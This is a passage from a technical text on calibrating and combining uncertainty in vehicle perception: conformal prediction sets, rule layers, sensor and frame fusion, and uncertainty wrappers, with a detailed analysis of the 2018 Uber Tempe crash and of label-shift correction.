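Coverage is also an average over labels, which matters even more for braking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames show a pedestrian. Sets that leave out "pedestrian" in all 50 can still reach a coverage of 95%. A team can prevent this by setting the cutoff for "pedestrian" using only calibration frames that show one. At least 90% of new frames with a pedestrian then get a set that includes "pedestrian", if those frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames that show one.

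Finally, the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the coverage a team gets varies around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and with 9,999 images the standard deviation is 0.3 points. Bastani, in *Research Statement*, describes conformal methods with "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which also limit the chance that the calibration set gives coverage below the target.

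The exchangeability assumption is hard to satisfy in driving data. Frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from another, so 1,000 calibration frames from three drives provide little information about a fourth. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods, covered in a later section, relax the assumption.

### Running a rule on every combination

The rule layer applies the rule to every possible combination of labels and collects the results. Suppose a car may enter a junction if the light is green and the crossing is clear. If the possible labels are {green} for the light and {clear, occupied} for the crossing, the two combinations give {enter, wait}, and a car programmed to be cautious waits.

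Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't affect the conclusion. If an object scores 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.45 for cyclist, and the car must brake for either, the rules map the set {pedestrian, cyclist} to {brake}. With a threshold of 0.5, neither label would reach the rule layer.

With many classes, every score can fall below the cutoff, leaving the set empty. A rule such as "continue if this is safe for every label in the set" then holds trivially, so the program has to treat an empty set as unknown.

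Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, turned this idea into a general method for programs that query images. They use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. The output set contains the true output with high probability. Developers can calibrate each network separately and reuse its sets in different programs, and the method also handles structured values such as lists. If the whole program is known in advance, calibrating some intermediate results as well makes the output sets smaller. On handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the method met its coverage guarantee with sets of reasonable size.

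A follow-up paper, *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows why such descriptions are necessary. In its example, a program counts the amounts above 5 in a handwritten ledger, and the sets of possible labels for four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The four combinations give a count of 2 or 3. But five digits with four possible labels each already have 1,024 combinations. Barnaby and colleagues therefore replace each set with an interval, so {0, 8} becomes "0 to 8". The program then runs only once, and the result includes every possible answer but can also include impossible ones. For example, the set {0, 8} rules out the digit being a 5, but the interval does not.

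They also reason backwards from a known answer. If another program counts the digits below 4 and a user confirms that the count is 2, the second digit must be 0, because 6, 7 and 9 are all too large.

Like calibration, these methods cannot help with a pedestrian the detector missed, because without a box there is no set.

### The union bound

The conclusion set is sure to contain the true conclusion only if every set that enters the rule contains its true label. If set $j$ misses with probability at most $\beta_j$, the union bound gives

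$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ sets misses}) \le \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \dots + \beta_k$$

This is the lower Fréchet bound in another form, so five sets with 90% coverage each guarantee only 50% joint coverage. To guarantee 90% joint coverage, each set needs 98% coverage.

The bound is only slightly conservative if the misses are independent, because five independent sets would still need 97.9% coverage each. If all five sets miss in the same frames, 90% coverage each would be enough.

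The extra coverage enlarges the sets. In the earlier example with 99 calibration images, the 98th score now sets the cutoff instead of the 90th. If the 98th score is 0.97, the cutoff for softmax scores drops from 0.15 to 0.03. The image that scored 0.936 for pedestrian now gets {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the more ambiguous one gets all three labels. A system with 21 concepts, such as those used with the BDD-OIA driving dataset, needs 99.5% coverage and at least 209 calibration images for each concept.

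### Removing impossible combinations

Some combinations of labels cannot occur, and a rule can remove them. Ledaguenel and colleagues start from a network with one sigmoid per concept and multiply the concept probabilities to get a probability for each whole combination. A single conformal cutoff then covers the whole combination, so the union bound is unnecessary, but each calibration image needs labels for all concepts. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a probability cutoff of $t$ allows at most $1/t$ combinations in the set, or 20 for a cutoff of 0.05.

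Suppose a network scores a red lamp at 0.6 and a green lamp at 0.5, and the cutoff is 0.15.

| Red | Green | Probability | After the rule "exactly one is lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit | unlit | 0.30 | kept |
| unlit | lit | 0.20 | kept |
| lit | lit | 0.30 | removed |
| unlit | unlit | 0.20 | removed |

Ledaguenel and colleagues call this semantic filtering. It adds almost no computation because checking a combination against a rule takes little time. Their other method, semantic conditioning, rescales the probabilities of the permitted combinations, in this example to 0.6 and 0.4, and computes the cutoff from calibration scores rescaled in the same way. It suits networks trained with the rule, because their scores can be uninformative without the rule. Conditioning can be intractable, but it is feasible if the rule compiles into a small enough circuit.

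Filtering keeps the coverage guarantee only if the true labels always obey the rule. The lamp rule fails whenever the light is amber, and filtering then deletes the true combination.

### COCOCO: making concepts and conclusions agree

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build separate sets for the concepts and for the conclusion, then use the rules to trim both. Their method, COCOCO, first builds a set for each concept and combines these into a set $\Gamma$ of concept combinations with a coverage of $1-\beta$, using the union bound. It then builds a set $\Upsilon$ of conclusions with a coverage of $1-\alpha$ from the probabilities that the model gives to its conclusions. If $g$ is the rule that maps concepts to a conclusion, a single revision step computes

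$$\Upsilon' = \Upsilon \cap g(\Gamma) \qquad \Gamma' = \Gamma \cap g^{-1}(\Upsilon)$$

A conclusion stays if at least one combination in $\Gamma$ leads to it, and a combination stays if it leads to a conclusion in $\Upsilon$.

One test task uses chest X-rays. Its four concepts are fracture, collapsed lung, airspace opacity, and nodule or mass, and its conclusion is a severity level equal to the number of findings present. If the concept sets rule out collapsed lung and nodule or mass but leave fracture and opacity undecided, four combinations remain, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 findings. If the conclusion set is {1, 3}, the revision removes severity 3, which no remaining combination supports, and keeps only the combinations "fracture alone" and "opacity alone".

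A second pass would change nothing. Each remaining conclusion follows from a combination in $\Gamma$, and that combination also remains because its conclusion is in $\Upsilon$. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the result is the largest consistent pair of sets inside the original two.

The revision costs some coverage. If the rules are correct and complete, the true combination stays only if it was in $\Gamma$ and the true conclusion was in $\Upsilon$. By the union bound,

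$$P(\text{true concepts} \in \Gamma') \ge 1-\alpha-\beta$$

and the same bound holds for the conclusion. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the guarantee is 80%. A team that wants 90% after the revision could set both to 0.05, and each of the four X-ray concepts would then need a coverage of 98.75%.

The table shows results for DeepProbLog with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. The sets before revision come from the closest earlier method, by Ramalingam and colleagues, which trims the conclusions but not the concepts.

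| Task | Concept combinations, before → after | Concept coverage, before → after | Conclusions in set | Conclusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.30 → 2.90 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| Photographs with visual attributes | 6.33 → 5.85 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.06 → 53.49 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 2.31 | 0.87 |
| Sums of two digits, with shortcuts | 100 → 12.13 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.90 |

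On the X-rays, the most likely combination was right only 47% of the time, so a set is useful. The revision removed 2.4 of 5.3 combinations on average, but in 8% of the images it removed the true combination, which happens when the conclusion set has missed the true severity. The revised sets are therefore smaller partly because their coverage is lower. Comparing them with unrevised sets that also cover 83% would isolate the benefit of the rules.

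The digit task shows how prediction sets expose a reasoning shortcut. The network learned only from sums and confused the digits, so calibration on labelled digits had to keep all 100 pairs to reach the target coverage. Revision reduced these to about 12 by using the known sum, which up to ten pairs of digits can share, but the network still could not identify the digits themselves.

In the photograph task, the rules are incomplete because they list the same attributes for dogs and horses, and the same attributes for cars and trucks. Correcting for this lowers the guarantee for the conclusion to 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%.

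### Choosing the size instead of the coverage

A doctor or driver may be able to use only a few alternatives, so Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a version in which the user sets the average size of the sets. It replaces the quantile with an e-value, a non-negative number whose average for the true label is at most 1:

$$E(x,y) = \frac{(n+1)\,s(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + s(x,y)}$$

An e-value $E$ exceeds $1/\beta$ with probability at most $\beta$, so the set keeps every label with $E < 1/\beta$. The method scores a combination of concepts by averaging their individual e-values. The average is still a valid e-value, so the method doesn't have to divide $\beta$ among the concepts. But averaging also dilutes strong evidence against one label. With five concepts and $\beta = 0.1$, a combination can stay in the set even if one concept has an e-value of 49, as long as the others are close to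 0.

On the X-rays, the user set limits of two conclusions and five combinations on average. The method returned averages of 1.80 and 3.57, and coverage was 91% for conclusions and 89% for concepts. Before the revision, the guaranteed coverage was 82% and 77%, respectively. The permitted miss rates of 18% and 23% add up in the revision, so the guarantee for the final sets is only 59%.

### Too many combinations for a street scene

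The X-rays have only 16 possible combinations, whereas the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million. Bortolotti and colleagues cite BDD-OIA as a case where listing the combinations becomes a bottleneck. The union bound makes this worse because stricter coverage leaves more concepts undecided, and 12 undecided concepts produce 4,096 combinations. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long as the model without it.

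A driving system could limit the problem by building sets only for the concepts that one rule uses. The braking rule needs "pedestrian", "in path" and "red light", which have eight possible combinations. The guarantee would then cover only that rule.

### COLEP: correcting the scores first

COLEP, a system by Kang and colleagues, uses rules at an earlier stage. It corrects the class scores with weighted rules, as in the octagon example, and builds the prediction sets from the corrected scores. It has 28 rules, each with a weight of 1.5, for 12 types of German traffic sign. The rules fall into three groups, covering shape, border colour and content such as "digit 50", and separate networks recognise these properties. The calibration set has 973 images, and the target coverage is 90%.

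COLEP is meant to keep coverage when an attacker changes the pixels. Attacked images are not exchangeable with calibration images, and Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues note that attacks often cause a significant loss of coverage. COLEP assumes a limit on the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and most tests set this limit at 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a change of about one grey level in 255 at every pixel of these small images, which is far less in total than the change made by a sticker on a sign.

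COLEP bounds the effect of an attack by averaging each network's output over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how far a small change to the image can move the score. It then carries the upper and lower limits on each score through the rules. The system can either calibrate with the worst-case scores, which enlarges the sets so that they keep their target coverage under attack, or keep the ordinary sets and calculate how low their coverage could fall.

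For each sign type, COLEP builds a yes-or-no set, and the final set lists every type for which "yes" is still possible. Kang and colleagues conclude that the final set contains the true type at least 90% of the time. This does not follow, because each yes-or-no cutoff comes from all calibration images, most of which show other types. Suppose the 12 types are equally common and a useless network scores every type at 0.01 on every image. For each type, "no" is correct in 92% of the images, so the yes-or-no sets can reach 90% coverage without ever including "yes". The final set is then always empty. Taking each cutoff only from images of that type would make the guarantee hold.

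With real networks, the measured coverage exceeded the target. The table compares COLEP with an earlier method that uses noisy copies but no rules, under a combination of four attacks.

| Dataset | Coverage, no rules | Coverage, COLEP | Set size, no rules | Set size, COLEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 12 types | 96.8% | 97.0% | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 91.0% | 92.3% | 3.56 | 2.55 |
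| Animals, 50 classes | 92.3% | 95.2% | 5.98 | 4.57 |

The rules shrank the sets on all three datasets without lowering coverage, but the reduction was smallest on traffic signs. The traffic-sign figures need checking, because the paper reports exactly the same four values for a different attack. Colour rules raised the guaranteed coverage on signs more than the other groups of rules did, because networks recognise colours more reliably than shapes. The rules added only 0.3 milliseconds to the 13.2 milliseconds a single network took per image.

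Applying the rules before calibration helps if a rule is wrong. One example in the paper is a rule that speed limit signs are square, when German ones are round. COLEP passes the calibration images through the same faulty rule, so with the gap closed, the error would enlarge the sets but not reduce coverage. In semantic filtering and COCOCO, a wrong rule can delete the true answer after calibration.

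### Sets compared with calibrated probabilities

Bastani argues that sets fit existing software more easily than probabilities do. An ordinary robot planner can avoid every obstacle in a prediction set, whereas planning with probabilities requires a different planner. Sets can also guarantee how safely the robot behaves. If the sets cover all obstacles with 99% probability, and the robot avoids everything in them, it avoids all obstacles at least 99% of the time. Conformal safety controllers, covered in a later section, rely on this.

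However, coverage does not give the error rate for the cases in which a rule acts. Suppose a detector returns a single label for 800 frames and all possible labels for 200. The 200 large sets always contain the true label, so with an overall coverage of 90%, the 100 misses all fall among the 800 single labels, and 12.5% of those are wrong. A car that keeps driving only when the set is {clear} acts on these single-label frames. A calibrated probability that the road is clear gives the error rate for such frames directly.

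A set also does not rank its members. With a cutoff of 0.05, a frame with a pedestrian probability of 0.2 and one with 0.9 both get {pedestrian, no pedestrian}. If dimming the headlights needlessly is twice as bad as failing to dim them for a pedestrian, the cost formula gives a threshold of 2/3. The car should then dim them only in the second frame, but a rule that receives only the set has to treat both frames alike.

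Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking needlessly, but a coverage level of 90% doesn't take that difference into account. If the sets have 90% coverage for pedestrians, the rule "brake if the set contains pedestrian" can still miss up to one in ten of them. A team can choose the coverage with the difference in mind, but it then has to weigh missed pedestrians against needless stops across all frames, using measured rates of both. With a calibrated probability, the rule can apply that trade-off separately in each frame.

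## Combining evidence over time and across sensors

A calibrated score or a prediction set describes one frame from one sensor. A moving car receives dozens of frames per second from several sensors, so an object that scores only 0.7 for "pedestrian" in one frame may be almost certain to be a pedestrian after five. The degree of certainty depends on whether the five frames provide independent evidence or repeat the same evidence.

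### Adding evidence in log-odds

Let $\pi$ be the probability of a pedestrian before any reading, and let $p_i$ be the calibrated score of reading $i$. The log-odds of a probability are $\ell(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. By Bayes' rule, a reading changes the log-odds from $\ell(\pi)$ to $\ell(p_i)$, so its own contribution is the difference. If the readings are independent given the truth, meaning that their errors are unrelated, the contributions add up:

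$$\ell(p) = \ell(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell(p_i) - \ell(\pi)\bigr)$$

With even prior odds, $\ell(\pi)$ is zero. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, and five such readings give odds of $(7/3)^5 \approx 69$ to 1, or a probability of 0.986. If the last four readings only repeat the first, including any error in it, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.7.

Forgetting to subtract the prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose only 10% of such scenes show a pedestrian and five independent readings each give a probability of 0.3. Each reading alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and together they raise it to 0.99. A program that assumes even prior odds treats each 0.3 as evidence against a pedestrian and computes 0.014.

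### When frames repeat the same error

Neighbouring video frames lie between these extremes. Sensor noise and motion blur change from one frame to the next, but the glare, the person's unusual coat and the network's weights stay the same.

A small model shows how much this matters. Half of all clips show a pedestrian, and a detector outputs either 0.7 or 0.3 for each frame, both calibrated. In some clips, the first output repeats in every later frame. In the rest, the outputs are independent given whether the clip shows a pedestrian. The table gives the correct probability of a pedestrian when every output is 0.7.

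| Share of clips that repeat | 5 frames | 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.986 | above 0.999999 |
| 10% | 0.873 | 0.700 |
| 50% | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.700 |

If even a tenth of the clips repeat the same reading in every frame, fifty unanimous frames are weaker evidence than five. Independent readings would occasionally disagree, so a long run of identical outputs almost certainly comes from a clip that repeats, and its frames together count as only one reading.

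A fusion rule can discount repetition among $n$ readings by multiplying each reading's contribution by a weight $w$ between $1/n$ and 1. At $w = 1$ the rule treats the readings as independent, and at $w = 1/n$ it averages their log-odds. For five frames in the second row, a weight of 0.455 gives the right answer by counting them as 2.3 independent readings. The same weight gives near certainty for fifty frames, so the weight has to shrink as frames accumulate.

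*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) measured overconfidence in 3D maps of indoor scenes, where each small cube of space gets a label from all the images that show it. The usual method multiplies the scores from those images as if they were independent. If 50 nearby views each give one of two classes a score of 0.51, the normalized product gives that class 0.88.

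Calibrating the single images hardly helped. For one network, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of the pixels from 0.124 to 0.114, but the error of the fused map only went from 0.451 to 0.450. When Marques and colleagues chose the temperature to suit the fused map instead, the map's error fell to 0.176 and that of the pixels rose to 0.546. This makes sense, because dividing the logits by $T$ before multiplying the scores is the same as giving each image a weight of $1/T$. A system whose rules use both single frames and the fused map therefore needs two separate corrections. (The error measure groups cases by their true class, so even a perfectly calibrated map may not reach zero.)

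Averaging the scores also did well. The best results usually came from a method that learns how much to discount repetition and how to weight each view by its distance, angle and predicted class. The benefit for decisions is less clear. In 500 simulated searches for household objects, a robot using averaged maps succeeded 60.4% of the time, against 59.6% for one that applied a threshold to each image, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

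### Camera, radar and lidar in the same rain

Different sensors share fewer causes of error than neighbouring frames do, but bad weather can still affect them all. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each miss 10% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 cases. If the misses are dependent, this can rise to 100 in 1,000, the Fréchet upper bound.

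Now suppose that 5% of these pedestrians appear in heavy rain, and that each sensor misses 60% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 7.4% in other weather. Each sensor still misses 10% on average, but all three sensors now miss about 11 pedestrians in 1,000, nearly all of them in the rain. This happens even though the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

The error matters most when no sensor detects a pedestrian. Suppose the prior probability of a pedestrian is 2% and false alarms are negligible. A fusion rule that uses the average miss rates multiplies the odds by 0.001, which lowers the probability to 0.002%. In heavy rain the correct factor is $0.6^3 = 0.216$, which gives 0.44%. This is above the braking threshold of about 0.1% from the earlier cost example, so the car should brake, but the fusion rule's estimate is too low to trigger braking. Dempster's rule has the same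 weakness because it also assumes independent sources.

The solution is to use separate miss rates for each kind of weather. These numbers are invented, and real sensors differ more from one another, since radar generally works better in rain and fog than cameras and lidar do. A team has to measure how often the sensors fail together, and the car has to detect rain.

### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) bases the uncertainty estimate on such conditions. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that treats the network as a black box and estimates how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. It covers errors from the network's own limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

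To assess input quality, the wrapper uses human-readable conditions such as rain, darkness or blur. A decision tree groups cases by these conditions, for example "heavy rain, strong blur", so that cases in the same group have similar error rates. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains, each group's error rate then comes from data that represent the intended use and were not used to build the tree. The wrapper reports an upper bound on that rate at a stated confidence level. For a group of 200 independent calibration images with no errors, the same calculation as the rule of three gives a bound of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence.

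A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope. A network trained on German traffic signs, for instance, should not classify signs in France, and a GPS position is enough to detect this. The wrapper combines both estimates into one figure. (Calibration itself can also fail outside the scope, which the next section covers.)

A safety engineer can read the tree and object to a group that makes no sense, which is impossible with a softmax score. But a slight increase in rain can move a frame into another group and make the estimate jump, a problem that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* tries to reduce. The confidence level also applies to each group separately. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 groups, and with 99.9% confidence in each group's bound, the union bound guarantees only 74% confidence that all the bounds hold.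 Finally, a bound for all types of sign together in heavy rain may be wrong for stop signs, which matters for a rule about stopping.

### A wrapper for sequences of traffic signs

The original wrapper handles each image separately. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, extended it to the series of images that a car records as it approaches a sign. A network classifies each image, and the most frequent label so far becomes the answer. The decision tree receives four additional inputs:

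- the share of images that agree with the answer
- the number of images so far
- the number of different labels so far
- the summed certainty of the images that agree

The tree can thus learn from data how much a repeated label is worth, without any assumption of independence.

The test used 1,307 series of German traffic sign images, with artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt, blur and other defects based on historical weather records. Groß and colleagues used 392 series for calibration and another 392 for testing, made 28 versions of each with different conditions, and cut every version to ten images. The error rate was 7.89% when each image was classified on its own. Voting lowered it to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image, though part of the latter gain comes from the sign being closer and larger by then.

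The table compares ways of estimating the uncertainty of the voted answer. Lower is better in both columns. The last column measures only how far the estimates understate the real error.

| Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
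| Vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, time-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The time-aware wrapper did best in both columns. In 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. The share of agreeing images and the summed certainty were enough to achieve the best Brier score.

Multiplying the estimated error probabilities was by far the most overconfident method. Groß and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the images, but the product would be too low even if the images were independent. If five independent images each have a 30% chance of error, the product is 0.2%, the chance that all five are wrong. But a majority vote between two labels fails if at least three are wrong, and the chance of that is 16%.

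The 99.9% figure is also less certain than it appears, because the roughly 110,000 calibration images come from only 392 original series. A standard binomial bound treats all the images as independent, which is the same mistake the wrapper avoids in use. The study also left out the scope check.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. Wrappers gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single labels, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For prediction sets, combining the two worked best for adapting set size to each case and maintaining coverage under different conditions. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied wrappers to numerical medical data and to models with much lower error rates.

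### Changing labels in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second record of the labels the car's perception system assigned to her.

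| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
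| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It therefore could not tell that she was moving sideways, and its predictions were wrong. The same thing happened in the handover from radar to lidar. The radar had estimated her speed, but the system treated the lidar detection as a new object with no history or known velocity.

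The second rule derived an object's goal from its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, but she was walking across it.

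The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could only increase braking gradually, so stopping from 44 mph took about 41 metres, a distance covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough.

### What a label distribution could have changed

Suppose the label scores had been 0.40 for vehicle, 0.35 for bicycle and 0.25 for pedestrian, and a moment later 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25. The top label changes from vehicle to bicycle, but the scores barely change and give no reason to infer a new object. A path predictor that receives all three scores can also account for a pedestrian crossing. Even if the probability of a pedestrian were only 5%, and the chance of that pedestrian crossing 10%, the combined probability would be 0.5%, five times the braking threshold used above.

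Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, built a predictor that uses the classifier's full distribution over classes. In a large Lyft driving dataset, they found that 2.1% of road users changed label while in view. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of these changes, because the wrong labels lasted too long. On a second dataset, from Tokyo, the average error of a three-second forecast was 0.65 metres with the full distribution and 0.69 metres with only the top label. On the Lyft data, the full distribution made almost no difference because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. Keeping the full distribution therefore helps only if the scores reflect the classifier's actual uncertainty.

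NTSB does not report the classifier's scores in the Tempe crash, so it is unknown whether "pedestrian" had a useful probability. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the system did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured movement, and only while the label stayed the same. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes needs no probabilities. Uber changed the software to do this after the crash, and also to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version labelled the victim a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes.

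Several failures had nothing to do with labels. Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that second. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In simulations of 20 variations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a video on a phone. The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributes several of the contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

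### Rules about the recent past

A temporal rule lets the rule layer use earlier detections. For example, the rule "a pedestrian seen in the last two seconds is still present" keeps the car waiting when someone walks behind a parked van. This rule would not have applied in the Tempe crash, because the system never output "pedestrian", but the same rule written for any object would have.

A monitor (a program that checks a rule while the system runs) only needs a timer that restarts at each sighting if the classifier outputs yes-or-no labels. If the classifier outputs probabilities instead, the monitor must compute the chance of at least one true sighting in 60 frames, which is two seconds at 30 frames per second. If every frame scores 0.02 and the monitor treats the frames as independent, the result is $1 - 0.98^{60} = 0.70$, and the car stops even though the road is empty. But if all 60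 scores reflect the same doubtful shadow, the correct probability is 0.02.

A better monitor keeps one running probability $b$ that a pedestrian is present. Before each new reading, it allows for the chance $q$ that the pedestrian has left and the chance $r$ that one has arrived:

$$b' = (1-q)\,b + r\,(1-b)$$

It then adds the log-odds contribution of the new reading, discounted for repetition. A reading contributes nothing while a van blocks the view. If $b$ was 0.95 when the pedestrian disappeared, and a pedestrian has a 10% chance of leaving each second, $b$ is still 0.77 after two seconds, ignoring new arrivals, when the two-second rule would drop the pedestrian. This is a hidden Markov model, and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites several earlier monitors of this kind.

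More complex rules need more states. Take "after a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, wait until the pedestrian has left it". A monitor can turn this into a small machine with two states, "clear" and "occupied", and track the probability $w$ of "occupied". If a frame scores "steps on" at $p$ and "has left" at $s$, and the monitor treats these as independent, the new value is

$$w' = (1-s)\bigl(w + (1-w)\,p\bigr)$$

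Suppose $w$ is 0.9 and the pedestrian stands still in the middle, while the network gives "has left" a score of 0.05 in every frame. After one second, or 30 frames, $w$ has dropped to 0.19, because the monitor has counted the same uncertainty as 30 separate chances for the pedestrian to leave. Counting it once would have lowered $w$ only to 0.86.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues tested machines of this type on sequences of 10 to 25 steps. At each step, a network classified three images of sound recordings, a probabilistic logic program derived events from the labels, and the machine updated the probabilities of its states. The task was to decide whether the whole sequence obeyed a rule, which a guess would get right half the time.

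| Rule | Accuracy with explicit rules | Accuracy of a purely neural model |
|---|---|---|
| After event r, event p does not occur | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Event s always follows event p | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Between events q and r, event s responds to event p | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network classified about 80% of the images correctly in all three tasks, so the explicit rules helped but could not make up for errors accumulating over a sequence. If errors were independent, all three images of a step would be classified correctly only about half the time. Lorello and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting in the part that tracks the states. They report accuracy but no calibration error, so the results don't show whether a monitor could have identified which of its verdicts were doubtful.

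## Calibration when conditions change

A correction fitted on one set of images can fail on another even if the network stays the same. In an earlier example, a pedestrian score of 0.1 was calibrated overall because only one in ten of the frames with that score was taken at night. Pedestrians appeared in 7% of the daytime frames and 37% of the night frames. If the car is later used more in the evening and half of the frames with that score are night frames, pedestrians will appear in 22% of them, but the score will still be 0.1.

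### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data the classifier receives in use. Three kinds are worth separating for a rule layer, because each needs a different remedy.

| What changes | Example | When the old scores can be corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Night, fog, a new camera | If the calibration set contains some similar images |
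| Class frequency | More pedestrians near a school | If each class still looks the same |
| Classes present | An armchair on the road | Never, because no score refers to the new class |

Real changes are often mixtures. At night there are fewer pedestrians, and those who remain are also harder to see.

### Correcting for a changed class frequency

Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the calibration frames but in 40% of the frames near a school. If pedestrians look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use it in this form, where $p_k$ is the calibrated score for class $k$, $\pi_k$ its old frequency and $\pi'_k$ its new one:

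$$p'_k = \frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p_k}{\sum_j (\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,p_j}$$

For a pedestrian score of 0.3, the numerator is (0.4/0.1) × 0.3 = 1.2. The other term in the sum is (0.6/0.9) × 0.7 = 0.47, so the corrected score is 1.2/1.67 = 0.72. The correction also matters for small scores. It raises a score of 0.0005 to 0.003, which is above the braking threshold of about 0.001 from the earlier cost example.

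The new frequency is usually unknown, but a method published by Saerens and colleagues in 2002 estimates it without labels. The method corrects all scores with the current estimate, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats. The detector from the first section scores every frame either 0.8 or 0.022, and near the school a third of the frames score 0.8. The first estimate is the average score, 0.28. The next two are 0.36 and 0.39, and the sequence approaches the true value of 0.40.

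Because the method averages scores, a bias in the average also biases the estimate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that temperature scaling leaves such a bias, even on images like those used to fit it. Vector scaling and other corrections with an offset for each class remove it on the calibration data. Zhang and colleagues avoid averaging. They start from the labels of the most confident predictions and update the class frequencies one image at a time, which gave better estimates on two standard sets of small images.

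All these methods fail if the appearance of objects changes too. At night, pedestrian scores may fall because pedestrians are harder to see. The methods would then underestimate the number of pedestrians, and the correction would lower pedestrian scores further.

### Current vision models in unfamiliar conditions

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate distribution shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues recount in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). Newer models behave differently under shift, but the problem remains unsolved.

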